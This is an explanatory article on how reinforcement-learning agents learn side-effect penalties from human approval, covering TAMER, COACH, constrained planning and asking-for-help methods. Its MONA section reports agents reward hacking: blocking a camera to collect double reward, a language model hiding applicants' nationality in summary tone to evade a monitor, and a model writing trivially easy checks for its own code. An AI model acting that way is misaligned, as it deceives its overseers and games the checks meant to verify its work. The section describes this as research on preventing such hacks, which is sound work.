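# Learning side-effect penalties from human approval and disapproval of an agent's actions

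## An agent, its task and a trainer who approves or disapproves

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act in ways that earn as much reward as possible. A designer writes the reward to describe a task. Anything the designer leaves out has no effect on the reward, so an agent can do its task well and still damage things along the way. Researchers call such damage a negative side effect, or side effect for short, meaning an unwanted change to the world that the agent's objective does not cover. One remedy is to let a person, the trainer, approve or disapprove of the agent's actions. The agent uses these signals to learn penalties for its side effects, then plans its behaviour again with those penalties included.

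*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collects examples of side effects from deployed machines. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. A self-driving car that passes every test on yielding to pedestrians may still drive fast through a puddle and soak people nearby. In both cases the objective is correct but incomplete, which distinguishes side effects from the wider problem of agents with the wrong goal.

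### The box and the rug

A robot has to push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible, and the shortest route crosses a rug. The robot's model of the room has all the information it needs to find the fastest route, but nobody thought to include the effect of pushing a box over a rug. So the robot pushes the box straight across and leaves a trail of dirt. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives this example and simulates it on a 15-by-15 grid.

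The usual notation for such a problem has five parts:

- A state, s, describes the situation at one moment. On the grid it holds the robot's two coordinates, whether the robot is pushing the box, and the type of surface in its cell.
- An action, a, is something the agent can do in a state, such as moving one cell to the left.
- A policy, π(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing: the probability that it takes action a in state s.
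- The reward, r(s, a), is a number for taking action a in state s. Here each move costs one unit of time, so r = −1.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. At γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away keeps about 60 per cent of its value, and at γ = 0 only the next signal matters.

Suppose the route over the rug takes ten moves, three of them with the box on the rug, and the route around it takes fourteen. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the total rewards are −10 and −14, so the robot goes over the rug. The surface type is part of the robot's state, but its reward does not depend on it.

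### Kinds of side effect

A side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task with no chance of causing it, and unavoidable otherwise. If a rug covers only the middle of the floor, the dirt is avoidable because the box can go around it, but if the rug covers the whole floor, every route to the goal dirties it. This definition doesn't account for how much less efficient the clean route is. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a user might well accept some dirt if the clean route took ten times as long.

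Side effects also differ in when they appear. The rug gets dirty as soon as the box moves onto it, so one state and one action are enough to identify the harm. Side effects of this kind are called "Markovian". Other side effects depend on a sequence of actions. Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, simulate a heating system that keeps rooms between 20 and 23.5 °C. The designer doesn't know that one of the rooms houses servers and should stay below 21 °C. A single time step above that limit does no harm, two or three in a row count as a mild side effect, and four or more as a severe one. A trainer who judges actions one at a time would have trouble knowing which to reject, because no single action causes the harm. Most methods that learn from approval avoid this problem by assuming that harm is immediate.

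### From approval labels to a new plan

Pointing a camera at the rug would not help the robot much. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe in their 2020 overview that an agent may detect a scratch it has made on a wall without recognising that the scratch is undesirable. A person has to supply that judgement, and people differ in what they tolerate.

The agent stores the judgement in a penalty function, c(s, a), which gives each state and action a penalty for the side effect it causes. Pushing the box over bare floor has zero penalty, and pushing it over the rug has a positive one. The designer overlooked the rug and so could not write c in advance, which means the agent has to compute an estimate, ĉ, from approval labels. Each approval label is a single piece of feedback, either approve or disapprove, or a grade on a scale.

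Learning runs in a loop. The agent acts, or proposes actions, and the trainer labels them. A learning algorithm then fits ĉ to the labels, and the agent computes a new policy that takes ĉ into account. The trainer can give labels at different times. Saisubramanian and colleagues have the agent pick state-action pairs at random and ask about each, though they concede that people may find it hard to judge an action in isolation. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), the evaluator reviews recorded behaviour between rounds of training, and the loop repeats until the policy settles. A trainer can also label actions by pressing a button while the agent is moving.

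Saisubramanian and colleagues record an approved action as a penalty of 0 and a disapproved one as the largest penalty in the problem, which is 10 in the box example. They then fit a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, to predict the penalty for state-action pairs that nobody has labelled. The forest uses only two features, whether the robot is pushing the box and what surface it is on. Because coordinates are not a feature, a "disapprove" in one corner of the rug raises the estimated penalty over the whole rug, and the trainer does not have to reject every cell.

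What remains is to weigh the penalty against the task. A common way is to solve a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises its task reward while keeping the total cost of its side effects under a limit d:

choose π to maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ ĉ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

E is the average over the runs the policy produces, and the sums are over the time steps of a run. In the example, three pushes over the rug at 10 each add up to 30, so the robot may carry on as before if d = 30 but must take the fourteen-move detour if d = 0. If the rug stretches from wall to wall, so that every route includes at least one push over it, no policy satisfies d = 0 and the user must accept a limit of at least 10.

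Other formulations balance reward and penalty differently. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) add the two together with fixed weights. Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first and minimise the penalty within a slack, the loss in task performance that the user accepts. They keep the two quantities separate partly because these may be measured in different units, such as minutes of pushing and the cost of cleaning a rug.

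### Why approval, and not some other feedback

Approval and disapproval are evaluative feedback, which tells the agent how good an executed action was but not what to do instead. A correction supplies the alternative, as when the trainer stops the robot at the edge of the rug and steers it left. In a demonstration the trainer drives the robot along the whole route, and in a comparison the trainer picks the better of two routes. In the formal definitions given in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), a rating maps a piece of behaviour to a number, a comparison orders two pieces, a correction changes a given piece into a better one, and a demonstration shows ideal behaviour without starting from anything the agent did. This last difference matters for side effects because a demonstration can show a route the agent has never tried, whereas a rating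 always concerns behaviour the trainer has observed (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*).

People use approval because it takes little effort or skill from the trainer. Someone who could not steer the robot can still see that the rug is dirty. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) make this point in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* with the phrase "everyone's a critic". They add that a trainer cannot demonstrate on some machines at all, either because the machines have too many moving parts for simple controls or because, like a simulated helicopter, they take an expert to fly. Measurements of the effort saved are scarcer. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares twelve people who answered preference questions with twelve others, from an earlier experiment, who corrected a robot by physically guiding it.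 On a standard workload questionnaire, the average score for physical demand was 3.8 in the first group and 31.7 in the second. The two groups took part in separate studies, and the first gave preferences rather than approval, but pressing a button to approve is unlikely to be more tiring than physically guiding a robot.

Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, observe that evaluative feedback gives only limited guidance towards the best policy and leaves the agent to find more by exploring. A "disapprove" on the rug rules out one push but gives no information about the other directions. This is probably less of a problem with side effects than when the trainer is teaching a task from nothing, because the robot already has a reward and a planner that can find the detour once the rug carries a penalty. Still, the best-known methods for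 learning from such signals were developed around teaching tasks. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two of them. TAMER picks the action with the highest predicted human reward, and COACH treats a signal as an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the current policy's average in that state.

### One label, from the rug to the new route

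The robot pushes the box onto the rug and leaves a brown streak. If the trainer is judging live behaviour, they can object only after the damage is done. Asking the trainer about the action beforehand, or training the robot in a simulator, avoids the damage, provided that the question or the simulator includes the rug.

Next, the trainer has to notice the streak. The box may hide it, or the trainer may be in another room. A trainer who sees the streak must also consider it harmful, and then respond. People get tired, and they may prefer praising to criticising. If the trainer gives no signal, the agent has to interpret the silence, and a system that treats silence as approval will record pushing the box over the rug as acceptable.

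If the trainer presses "disapprove" a second late, when the box is already back on bare floor, the agent may attach the penalty to a harmless push. It has to work out which earlier action the signal refers to, a problem called credit assignment. The problem is harder when the trainer watches the whole run before rejecting it, because any step could be the reason.

The agent may also misread the label. Perhaps the trainer disapproved because the robot was slow and didn't think about the rug. A plain "disapprove" is also the same for a faint mark as for a ruined carpet, so it leaves out the side effect's severity, meaning how bad it is for the person who bears it. Experiments can leave out much of this human part of the process. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that any feedback the agent receives is immediate and accurate, and they generate their approval labels by simulation. Their results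 are therefore evidence of what an agent can do with good labels, but hardly of whether people supply them.

The learning algorithm can fail to learn from correct labels if the robot's state leaves out a relevant feature. Without the surface type, for example, the algorithm could not distinguish pushing on the rug from pushing on bare floor. It would receive both "approve" and "disapprove" for what it treats as the same situation, and could only penalise pushing everywhere or nowhere. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the simulated robot's state, the robot became worse at avoiding the side effect. Missing labels are also a problem, because ĉ is a guess for any surface that no trainer has judged.

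The robot then makes a new plan. If the limit d is generous, the robot may keep crossing the rug even if its penalty is accurate. If d is zero and every route incurs a penalty, the constrained problem has no solution. If there is a detour, the robot takes it, using fourteen moves instead of ten and passing through a part of the room where nobody has yet watched it push a box.

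## How TAMER and COACH learn from approval

When a trainer presses "disapprove", the robot receives a number, perhaps −1, and needs a rule for changing its behaviour in response. TAMER and COACH are two such rules. TAMER keeps a running prediction of the number, while COACH uses the number once to adjust the policy, then discards it. Both were tested on teaching whole tasks without a written reward function, not on side effects.

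### TAMER predicts the trainer's signal

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe TAMER, which stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. They assume that the trainer has a function H(s, a) in mind that gives a number to every action in every state. The agent cannot see H, so it builds an estimate, Ĥ, by repeating five steps:

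1. Read h, the trainer's signal since the last time step.
2. If h is not zero, compute the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for the action just taken.
3. Move Ĥ(s, a) towards the signal by a fraction of the error. This fraction is the step size.
4. Observe the new state and compute Ĥ for every available action.
5. Take the action with the highest prediction and wait for the next time step.

Suppose the robot pushes the box onto the rug and its prediction for that action is 0. The trainer's −1 gives an error of −1, and with a step size of 0.5 the prediction falls to −0.5. A second −1 gives an error of −0.5, and the prediction falls to −0.75. Knox and Stone used a linear model, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of features. If one feature is "pushing on a rug", a single signal changes the prediction for pushes anywhere on the rug, as it did with the random forest.

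When h is zero, the agent skips steps 2 and 3. Knox and Stone explain that the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped giving feedback because the agent already behaves well. If the agent treated silence as a score of 0, its prediction for the rug would gradually rise again whenever the trainer looked away.

Step 5 is unusual because learning agents normally try some actions at random to learn about alternatives. TAMER mostly doesn't need to, because the trainer keeps disapproving of a bad action until its predicted approval falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. Avoiding random actions suits a robot near a rug, since a random move could stain the rug. Knox and Stone add that the agent needs some other way of exploring if there are good actions the trainer doesn't know about.

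For TAMER to behave well, Ĥ only has to rank the actions in the same order as H. With few signals and small steps, the predictions may never reach the true values, and Knox and Stone accept this. In a penalty function, the size of the penalties also matters, because a planner weighs them against the task. Suppose the detour takes the robot four extra moves, while crossing the rug takes three pushes over it. A penalty of 1 per push adds only 3 to crossing, so the robot crosses. A penalty of 10 per push adds 30, so the robot goes around, even though both penalties rank the actions in the same order.

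Knox and Stone tested TAMER with people who knew nothing about the algorithm, at least a quarter of whom could not program. Nine of them taught an agent to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game, whereas one of the better automatic learners needed 120 games to reach 50. Other automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Another nineteen people taught a simulated car to rock back and forth between two hills until it had enough speed to climb out. Their agents did better than a well-tuned automatic learner for the first five attempts and about as well afterwards. So untrained people can give signals good enough to teach from, at least when someone has told them exactly what score to aim for, but a trainer watching for side effects has no such score.

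### Why TAMER's discount factor is 0

TAMER chooses the action with the highest predicted human signal and ignores later signals, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. The agent doesn't need to look further ahead because the trainer has already done so. Someone who sees the robot turn towards the rug knows it will leave a stain and can disapprove immediately, so the signal already reflects the turn's long-term consequences. Adding up later signals would count the same stain again. It may also teach the agent to go round in circles collecting praise.

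Knox and Stone conclude that H is "not an exact replacement for a reward function", and it isn't one for a penalty function either. In the constrained problem, the planner adds up ĉ over the route's steps. If the trainer disapproves of the turn towards the rug as well as the three pushes over it, and each disapproval counts as 10, the route's penalties total 40, although the stain warrants only 30. The planner also penalizes the turn even when the robot would have stopped at the edge. A designer can therefore store TAMER's predictions as penalties only if the trainer judges each action by the harm it does at that moment.

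### The same action, praised or criticised

TAMER works best if H stays constant. Knox and Stone suspected that H changes, because trainers probably expect more of an agent as it improves, but they had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

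The participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it by a roundabout route, and a "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided it. After each step, the participant moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise and treats), with 0 marked "Do Nothing". The dog walked the course three times, but the experimenters had programmed its behaviour in advance, so the feedback had no effect. The groups saw different behaviour only on the first two walks, and on the last walk every dog was "alright". Any difference in how people judged the first step of the last walk therefore had to come from what they had seen or heard about the dog earlier.

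| Group | First two walks | Last walk | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | bad | alright | 9.8 | 24 |
| Steady | alright | alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Degrading | good | alright | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had been bad and to criticise it otherwise. The improving group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01), while the steady and degrading groups did not differ reliably. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent and argue that it resembles the advantage. The experiment supports policy dependence better than it supports the resemblance, because a dog that behaves exactly as before has an advantage of about zero, yet the steady dogs got clearly negative feedback. Perhaps participants were impatient with a dog that still hadn't found the shortest route. The paper doesn't give the number of participants.

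### COACH puts the signal in place of the advantage

COACH stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second learned component that estimates how good the actor's choices are. The quantity that matters for the update is the advantage:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here Q^π(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy π from then on. V^π(s) is the average of Q^π over the actions that the policy might choose in s. MacGlashan and colleagues drop the learned critic and let the trainer do its job. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, each signal f changes them by

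Δθ = α · f · ∇θ π(a | s) / π(a | s)

The gradient, ∇θ π(a | s), is the direction to move θ to make the action just taken more likely. The learning rate, α, sets the size of the move. Approval makes the action more likely, disapproval makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(a | s) compensates for rare actions getting few chances to be updated.

Suppose the trainer thinks going around the rug is worth 10 more than crossing it, after allowing for the extra moves. If going around has a value of 0, crossing has a value of −10. When the robot crosses half the time, its average is −5, so going around has an advantage of +5 and crossing has one of −5. Once the robot has improved and crosses only one time in ten, its average is −1, so the advantages become +1 and −9. The signal for crossing has nearly doubled, though crossing stains the rug no more than before.

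This is exactly right for COACH. In the simplest policy, the probability p of crossing rises with a single number θ. If p is the logistic function of θ, a standard choice, the average update to θ is −10αp(1 − p), which is −2.5α at p = 0.5 and −0.9α at p = 0.1. The updates shrink as the robot settles on the detour, and the trainer's praise fades without harming what the robot has learned.

An action's advantage can change sign as the agent's behavior changes. MacGlashan and colleagues show this with three actions, where the middle one earns praise while the agent mostly picks the worst and criticism once it mostly picks the best. On the rug, the middle action might be to clip a corner, worth −4. Clipping the corner has an advantage of about +6 for a robot that nearly always drives across the middle, and −4 for one that nearly always goes around. This feedback makes sense for teaching, since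 it rewards progress, but it is misleading as a record of side effects because the trainer has approved of an action that still dirties the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues' method records every approved action as a penalty of 0, so it would treat clipping the corner as harmless.

### What each algorithm leaves for a penalty function

TAMER learns a function that covers every state and action, and a designer can flip its sign and store it as a penalty. COACH instead learns a policy, which goes around the rug but contains no value for how bad crossing it would be. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same distinction, classing TAMER as a replacement for the reward and COACH as guidance that acts on the gradient.

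This matters when the user's limits or the task change after training. If the user decides that a little dirt is fine, or sends the box to a different door, a planner can combine the stored penalty with the new limit or task. A COACH agent may well avoid rugs in the new task too, if its policy depends on the surface, but the user can't weigh that avoidance against other goals without giving more feedback. TAMER as published doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it ignores the task reward, so the trainer must also teach the agent to push the box. Methods for side effects tend to combine TAMER's prediction step with a planner, as Saisubramanian and colleagues do with their random forest.

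Policy-dependent signals distort the stored penalty, though. Early in training, TAMER might learn to predict −5 for crossing and +5 for going around, a gap of 10. Later the robot mostly goes around, so most new signals are +1s for the detour. The prediction for the detour falls towards +1, while the prediction for crossing, which the robot now rarely updates, stays near −5. The gap shrinks to about 6. The robot still prefers the detour, but the stored penalty understates how bad the stain is.

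The true gap can be recovered in principle. At any one moment the two advantages differ by exactly 10, whatever the policy, because both subtract the same average. The trainer's signals are therefore more comparable when they are given close together than when they come from different stages of training. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) similarly assumes that trainers' standards drift, so it turns their scores into comparisons between pieces of behaviour within a short time window.

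The distortion also disappears once the agent always takes the best action. Its average is then 0, and crossing gets its optimal advantage of −10, the full difference. But a robot that never crosses the rug gives the trainer no crossings to judge. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines using optimal advantages learned from comparisons as a reward. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so an agent that maximises the total still behaves optimally. However, the −10 already accounts for the extra moves on the longer route, so adding it to the task reward would count them twice.

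TAMER also has trouble when signals vary in strength. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. Shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer then gave it a single reward for staying, and it drove forward. One reward was less than TAMER had predicted, so the error was negative and the prediction for staying fell below the one for driving. A mild penalty can weaken a learned one in the same way. If the stored prediction for the rug is −8 and the trainer gives a −1, the error is +7, and TAMER now rates crossing the rug more highly. Labels with one fixed strength avoid this problem, as does COACH, because any disapproval it receives makes the action less likely.

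In the same study, COACH learned all five of the behaviours that one of the authors taught the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three, and failed at the two that required building one behaviour on top of another. In a simulated comparison, COACH also did best when the computer generated feedback from the advantage, and TAMER never improved in 29 per cent of runs. TAMER did slightly better than COACH when the feedback depended only on the action. The 29 per cent figure may not apply to Knox and Stone's version of TAMER, which corrects a prediction error. The simplified version in this test added a fraction of each signal to a running total, and the two can respond quite differently to a changing signal.

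### Which kinds of feedback COACH can learn from

Nobody can tell in advance which kind of feedback a trainer will give. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analyse three possibilities:

- **Reward feedback** scores the immediate result of the action. On the rug, that is the stain made by this push.
- **Policy feedback** is 1 if the action is what the trainer would have done and 0 otherwise.
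- **Advantage feedback** scores the action against the agent's current behaviour, as in the +5 and −5 above.

The real-time version of COACH keeps an eligibility trace, a running sum of recent gradients, so that one feedback signal also adjusts the actions that led up to it. The trace also helps when feedback arrives late. A setting λ controls how quickly older actions fade from the sum.

MacGlashan and colleagues argued that COACH converges under advantage feedback to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, and Shah and colleagues accept this. They find that COACH also converges under reward and policy feedback, but possibly to a poor policy, because it ignores the discount factor γ. In their example, an agent chooses between two paths. The right-hand path gives a reward of about 10 at once, while the left-hand path gives about 4 at first and about 14 in the end. Going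 left is better if γ is above 0.6, and going right is better if it is below. COACH goes left regardless, because it behaves as if γ were 1.

Their fix, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ and does not decay the trace. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback. The proof for reward feedback shows convergence to a local optimum or a saddle point (where updates stall even though a better policy is nearby). The proof for policy feedback assumes that E-COACH gets close to the best policy for a substitute problem in which the 1s and 0s are the rewards. All three proofs require a trainer who applies one scheme consistently, which the dog experiment gives little reason to expect. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH did well with each kind of feedback. TAMER did badly with reward feedback, because it chooses actions based only on the next signal, and had some trouble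 with advantage feedback.

Of the three kinds of feedback, a penalty function needs reward feedback, but Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that trainers don't typically give it. Asking people to "disapprove of damage" may produce feedback closer to reward than asking them to teach a task, but neither the TAMER nor the COACH experiments tested this.

### Deep TAMER and Deep COACH

The original experiments used features that a programmer chose by hand. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network that predicts the trainer's signal from images. Nine people each spent 15 minutes teaching an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, giving around 1,000 signals per session. Six of the nine agents outscored their own trainers. Five other people tried the original TAMER on the same images and made no progress.

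*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) did the same for COACH in the video game Minecraft. The agent learned to walk to a gold block, and to patrol the edge of a room, in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 feedback signals. Two of the authors were the trainers, so the result shows what experts can achieve but is little evidence of how ordinary users would do. The trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, which is consistent with interpreting feedback as an advantage but could also reflect fatigue.

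Both systems compress each image with a network that was first trained to reconstruct images and is then held fixed while the person gives feedback. The agent therefore needs far fewer feedback signals. However, a side effect such as a faint mark on a rug contributes little to the reconstructed image, so the compression may lose it. If it does, disapproval cannot teach the agent to avoid making the mark.

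*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts TAMER among the first papers to use an approach similar to the one developers now use to train language models. The modern version usually learns a reward from comparisons and then maximises it, so it generally doesn't use TAMER's discount factor of 0.

### MONA and the return of short-sighted learning

The short-sighted part has come back for a different reason. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worry about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They are most concerned about hacks that take several steps, because an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent chooses

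π(s) = argmaxₐ [ rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a) ]

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later on. As in TAMER, the discount factor is 0 and the foresight comes from the person. Unlike TAMER, MONA keeps a task reward alongside the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, so it gains nothing by setting up a trick for a future step. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present one.

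One of their three tests closely resembles the example of the box and the rug. An agent on a grid is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in. There are two boxes, each worth a reward of 1, so an agent can score twice by first pushing a box in front of the camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. The approval came from a computed value function for the intended behaviour, not from a person. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the contrast using the public code and begins to test learned approval.

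The other two tests used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, which got past a monitor looking for it. Under MONA, with the same rewards, it didn't. In the other test, the model wrote checks for its own computer code, and ordinary training taught it to write checks so easy that its code could hardly fail them.

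MONA cannot stop a hack that takes a single step, and it rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

Their most relevant result for side effects is that the smuggling came back when they based approval on how the loan decision turned out, even though the agent was still short-sighted. They got that outcome by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task. They conclude that the overseer should approve an action because it looks like a good idea, without waiting to see its results. Trainers who watch for side effects usually look at results, such as the streak on the rug. If they judge each push by how the room looks at the end, a robot could earn their approval by leaving the box on top of the stain.

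## The side effect has to happen before it can be disapproved of

TAMER and COACH learn from feedback on actions the agent has already taken. In Tetris this does no harm, because a badly placed piece spoils only a practice game. But when the robot dirties the rug, the trainer's first "disapprove" comes after the first brown streak. The total damage depends mostly on how many different things the robot can damage and how reliably the trainer reacts.

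### The cost of the first labels

Suppose a household robot can cause 20 kinds of side effect that share no features, so a label on one gives no information about the others. Whenever a side effect occurs, the trainer disapproves with probability q, and one disapproval is enough to stop that kind for good. The average number of times each kind occurs, counting the occurrence that draws the disapproval, is

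1·q + 2·(1 − q)q + 3·(1 − q)²q + … = 1/q

If the trainer reacts half the time, each kind of side effect occurs twice on average before the trainer disapproves of it, for a total of about 40 side effects across the 20 kinds. Even if the trainer never missed one, there would still be 20. The chance that a given kind occurs four times without disapproval is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, so this will probably happen with at least one of the 20.

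These numbers are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that one disapproval is enough. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent to collect apples in a simulated arena without walls. The agent automatically lost a point every time it fell off the edge, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to.

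Generalisation lowers the count. If the 20 kinds form five groups with shared features, such as stains on fabric or scratches on wood, one disapproval can cover a whole group, and the expected total falls from 40 to 10. The random forest that Saisubramanian and colleagues used works this way when it extends a label from one cell to the whole rug. But the first harm in each group still has to happen, because the agent can only generalise from harms that have already happened. A streak on a rug will wash out, but breaking a vase is permanent, and if the vase is the first fragile thing the robot knocks over, no earlier label could have prevented the damage.

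*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing in its experience distinguishes them, so no learning rule can guarantee the right choice without a further assumption or outside help.

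Generalisation can prevent an irreversible harm if a less serious one with the same features comes first. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that a robot might learn from dropping plastic cups before it handles porcelain, though they did not test this. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. Ten or even forty accidents of that kind may be acceptable.

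### Once the robot avoids an action, the labels stop

Suppose the trainer mistakes an old doormat for a good rug and disapproves when the robot pushes the box over it. The robot then avoids the doormat, so the trainer never gets another crossing to judge, and the mistake stays in the penalty function. A mistaken approval is easier to correct because the robot repeats the action, which gives the trainer another chance to object.

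Even a careful trainer will mistakenly disapprove of a harmless action if the robot does it often enough. If each label on the action has a 5 per cent chance of being a mistaken disapproval, and the robot drops the action after one disapproval, the chance that it has dropped the action after n labels is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That chance passes one half at the fourteenth label and reaches 92 per cent at the fiftieth. An algorithm that averages several labels would be less sensitive to a single mistake, but the robot would also leave more streaks on the real rug before it stopped crossing it.

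Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, measured how quickly the supply of bad actions runs out. They had a person watch an agent play the video game Pong and block it whenever it was about to move its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, which they had declared a catastrophe. At first, about one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe. After 200,000 frames the figure was about one in 100,000. They estimate the human time needed as

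time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

Their classifier needed 120 examples, and the person took 0.8 seconds per observation. At the rate examples initially appeared, collecting them would take a little over four hours of watching. At the later rate, teaching the same simple rule would have taken 110 days.

An agent may also forget what it learned from a penalty. Saunders and colleagues compared blocking catastrophic actions with giving a large penalty after each catastrophe, and the penalised agent never stopped causing them. To find out why, they measured how often an agent that had mastered Pong still attempted the forbidden move. It did so about once in 80 episodes while learning continued, but not at all after they switched off both learning and random choice. During learning, the probability it gave to the move drifted between one in a billion and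 0.3. The network was overwriting what it had learned about the move because it saw hardly any fresh examples of it. A separate penalty function should be less prone to this, provided that the designer keeps the old labels and refits the function to all of them.

Keeping old labels also keeps the mistaken ones. If the robot asked about the crossing instead of making it, the person could reconsider the doormat without the risk of another streak.

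### Asking before acting

The random questions in Saisubramanian and colleagues' approval method already work like this, since the trainer judges proposed actions, not executed ones. With a simulated trainer who disapproved of every side effect, 500 questions greatly reduced the damage. That is roughly two questions for each of the grid's 225 cells, and a real trainer might well lose patience.

Isolated actions are also hard to judge because they do not show what the agent is doing overall. A trainer asked whether the robot may push the box one cell to the left cannot tell whether the push begins a detour or leads onto the rug. In *Parenting*, Frye and Feige recommend asking about larger actions that a person can understand, perhaps with a video forecast of each.

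In the Parenting algorithm, how often the agent asks the trainer for guidance depends on how familiar its surroundings are. If the agent has already asked f times in the same local situation, it asks again with probability pᶠ, so it always asks the first time. With p = 0.5 the probability halves after each question, while with p = 0.99 it is still about 90 per cent after ten. When the agent asks, it offers two candidate actions, and the trainer picks one, accepts either or rejects both. In familiar surroundings the agent acts by itself and sometimes records what it does, so that the trainer can compare two clips later.

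Frye and Feige tested this on a small grid where the agent could fall into water and die. They trained each version of the agent from scratch 1,000 times.

| Version | Deaths in training | Questions before acting | Comparisons of past clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2300 | none | none |
| Past clips only | 47 | none | 51 |
| Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

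The second and fourth rows have almost the same number of answers, 51 and 49, and each answer compared two single actions. There were 47 deaths when the trainer judged actions afterwards and fewer than one when it judged them beforehand. This is unusually direct evidence that the timing of the feedback matters. However, the trainer was a program that always answered correctly, whereas a person could misjudge the drop and send the agent into the water.

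In Parenting, the only feedback on executed actions comes from comparisons of past clips, which don't express approval or disapproval. Parenting also trains the policy directly, without learning a penalty function. Its training did carry over to new grids, however. In a task where the agent could push a box irreversibly into a corner, agents that had already learned on 20 or 40 similar grids needed fewer questions on ten new ones.

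An agent that can ask for help still has to decide when it can stop asking. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what the mentor would do. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so a 99.9 per cent chance per step leaves only 37 per cent after 1,000 steps. They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor can always avoid one.

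The outlook improves if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and advice carries over between similar situations. The second condition is

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a constant. In words, following the advice for a nearby situation x′ costs at most an amount proportional to the distance. Under these conditions, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor shrink towards zero. Bare floor and rug can be neighbouring cells, so the distance has to take account of the surface and not just the robot's position.

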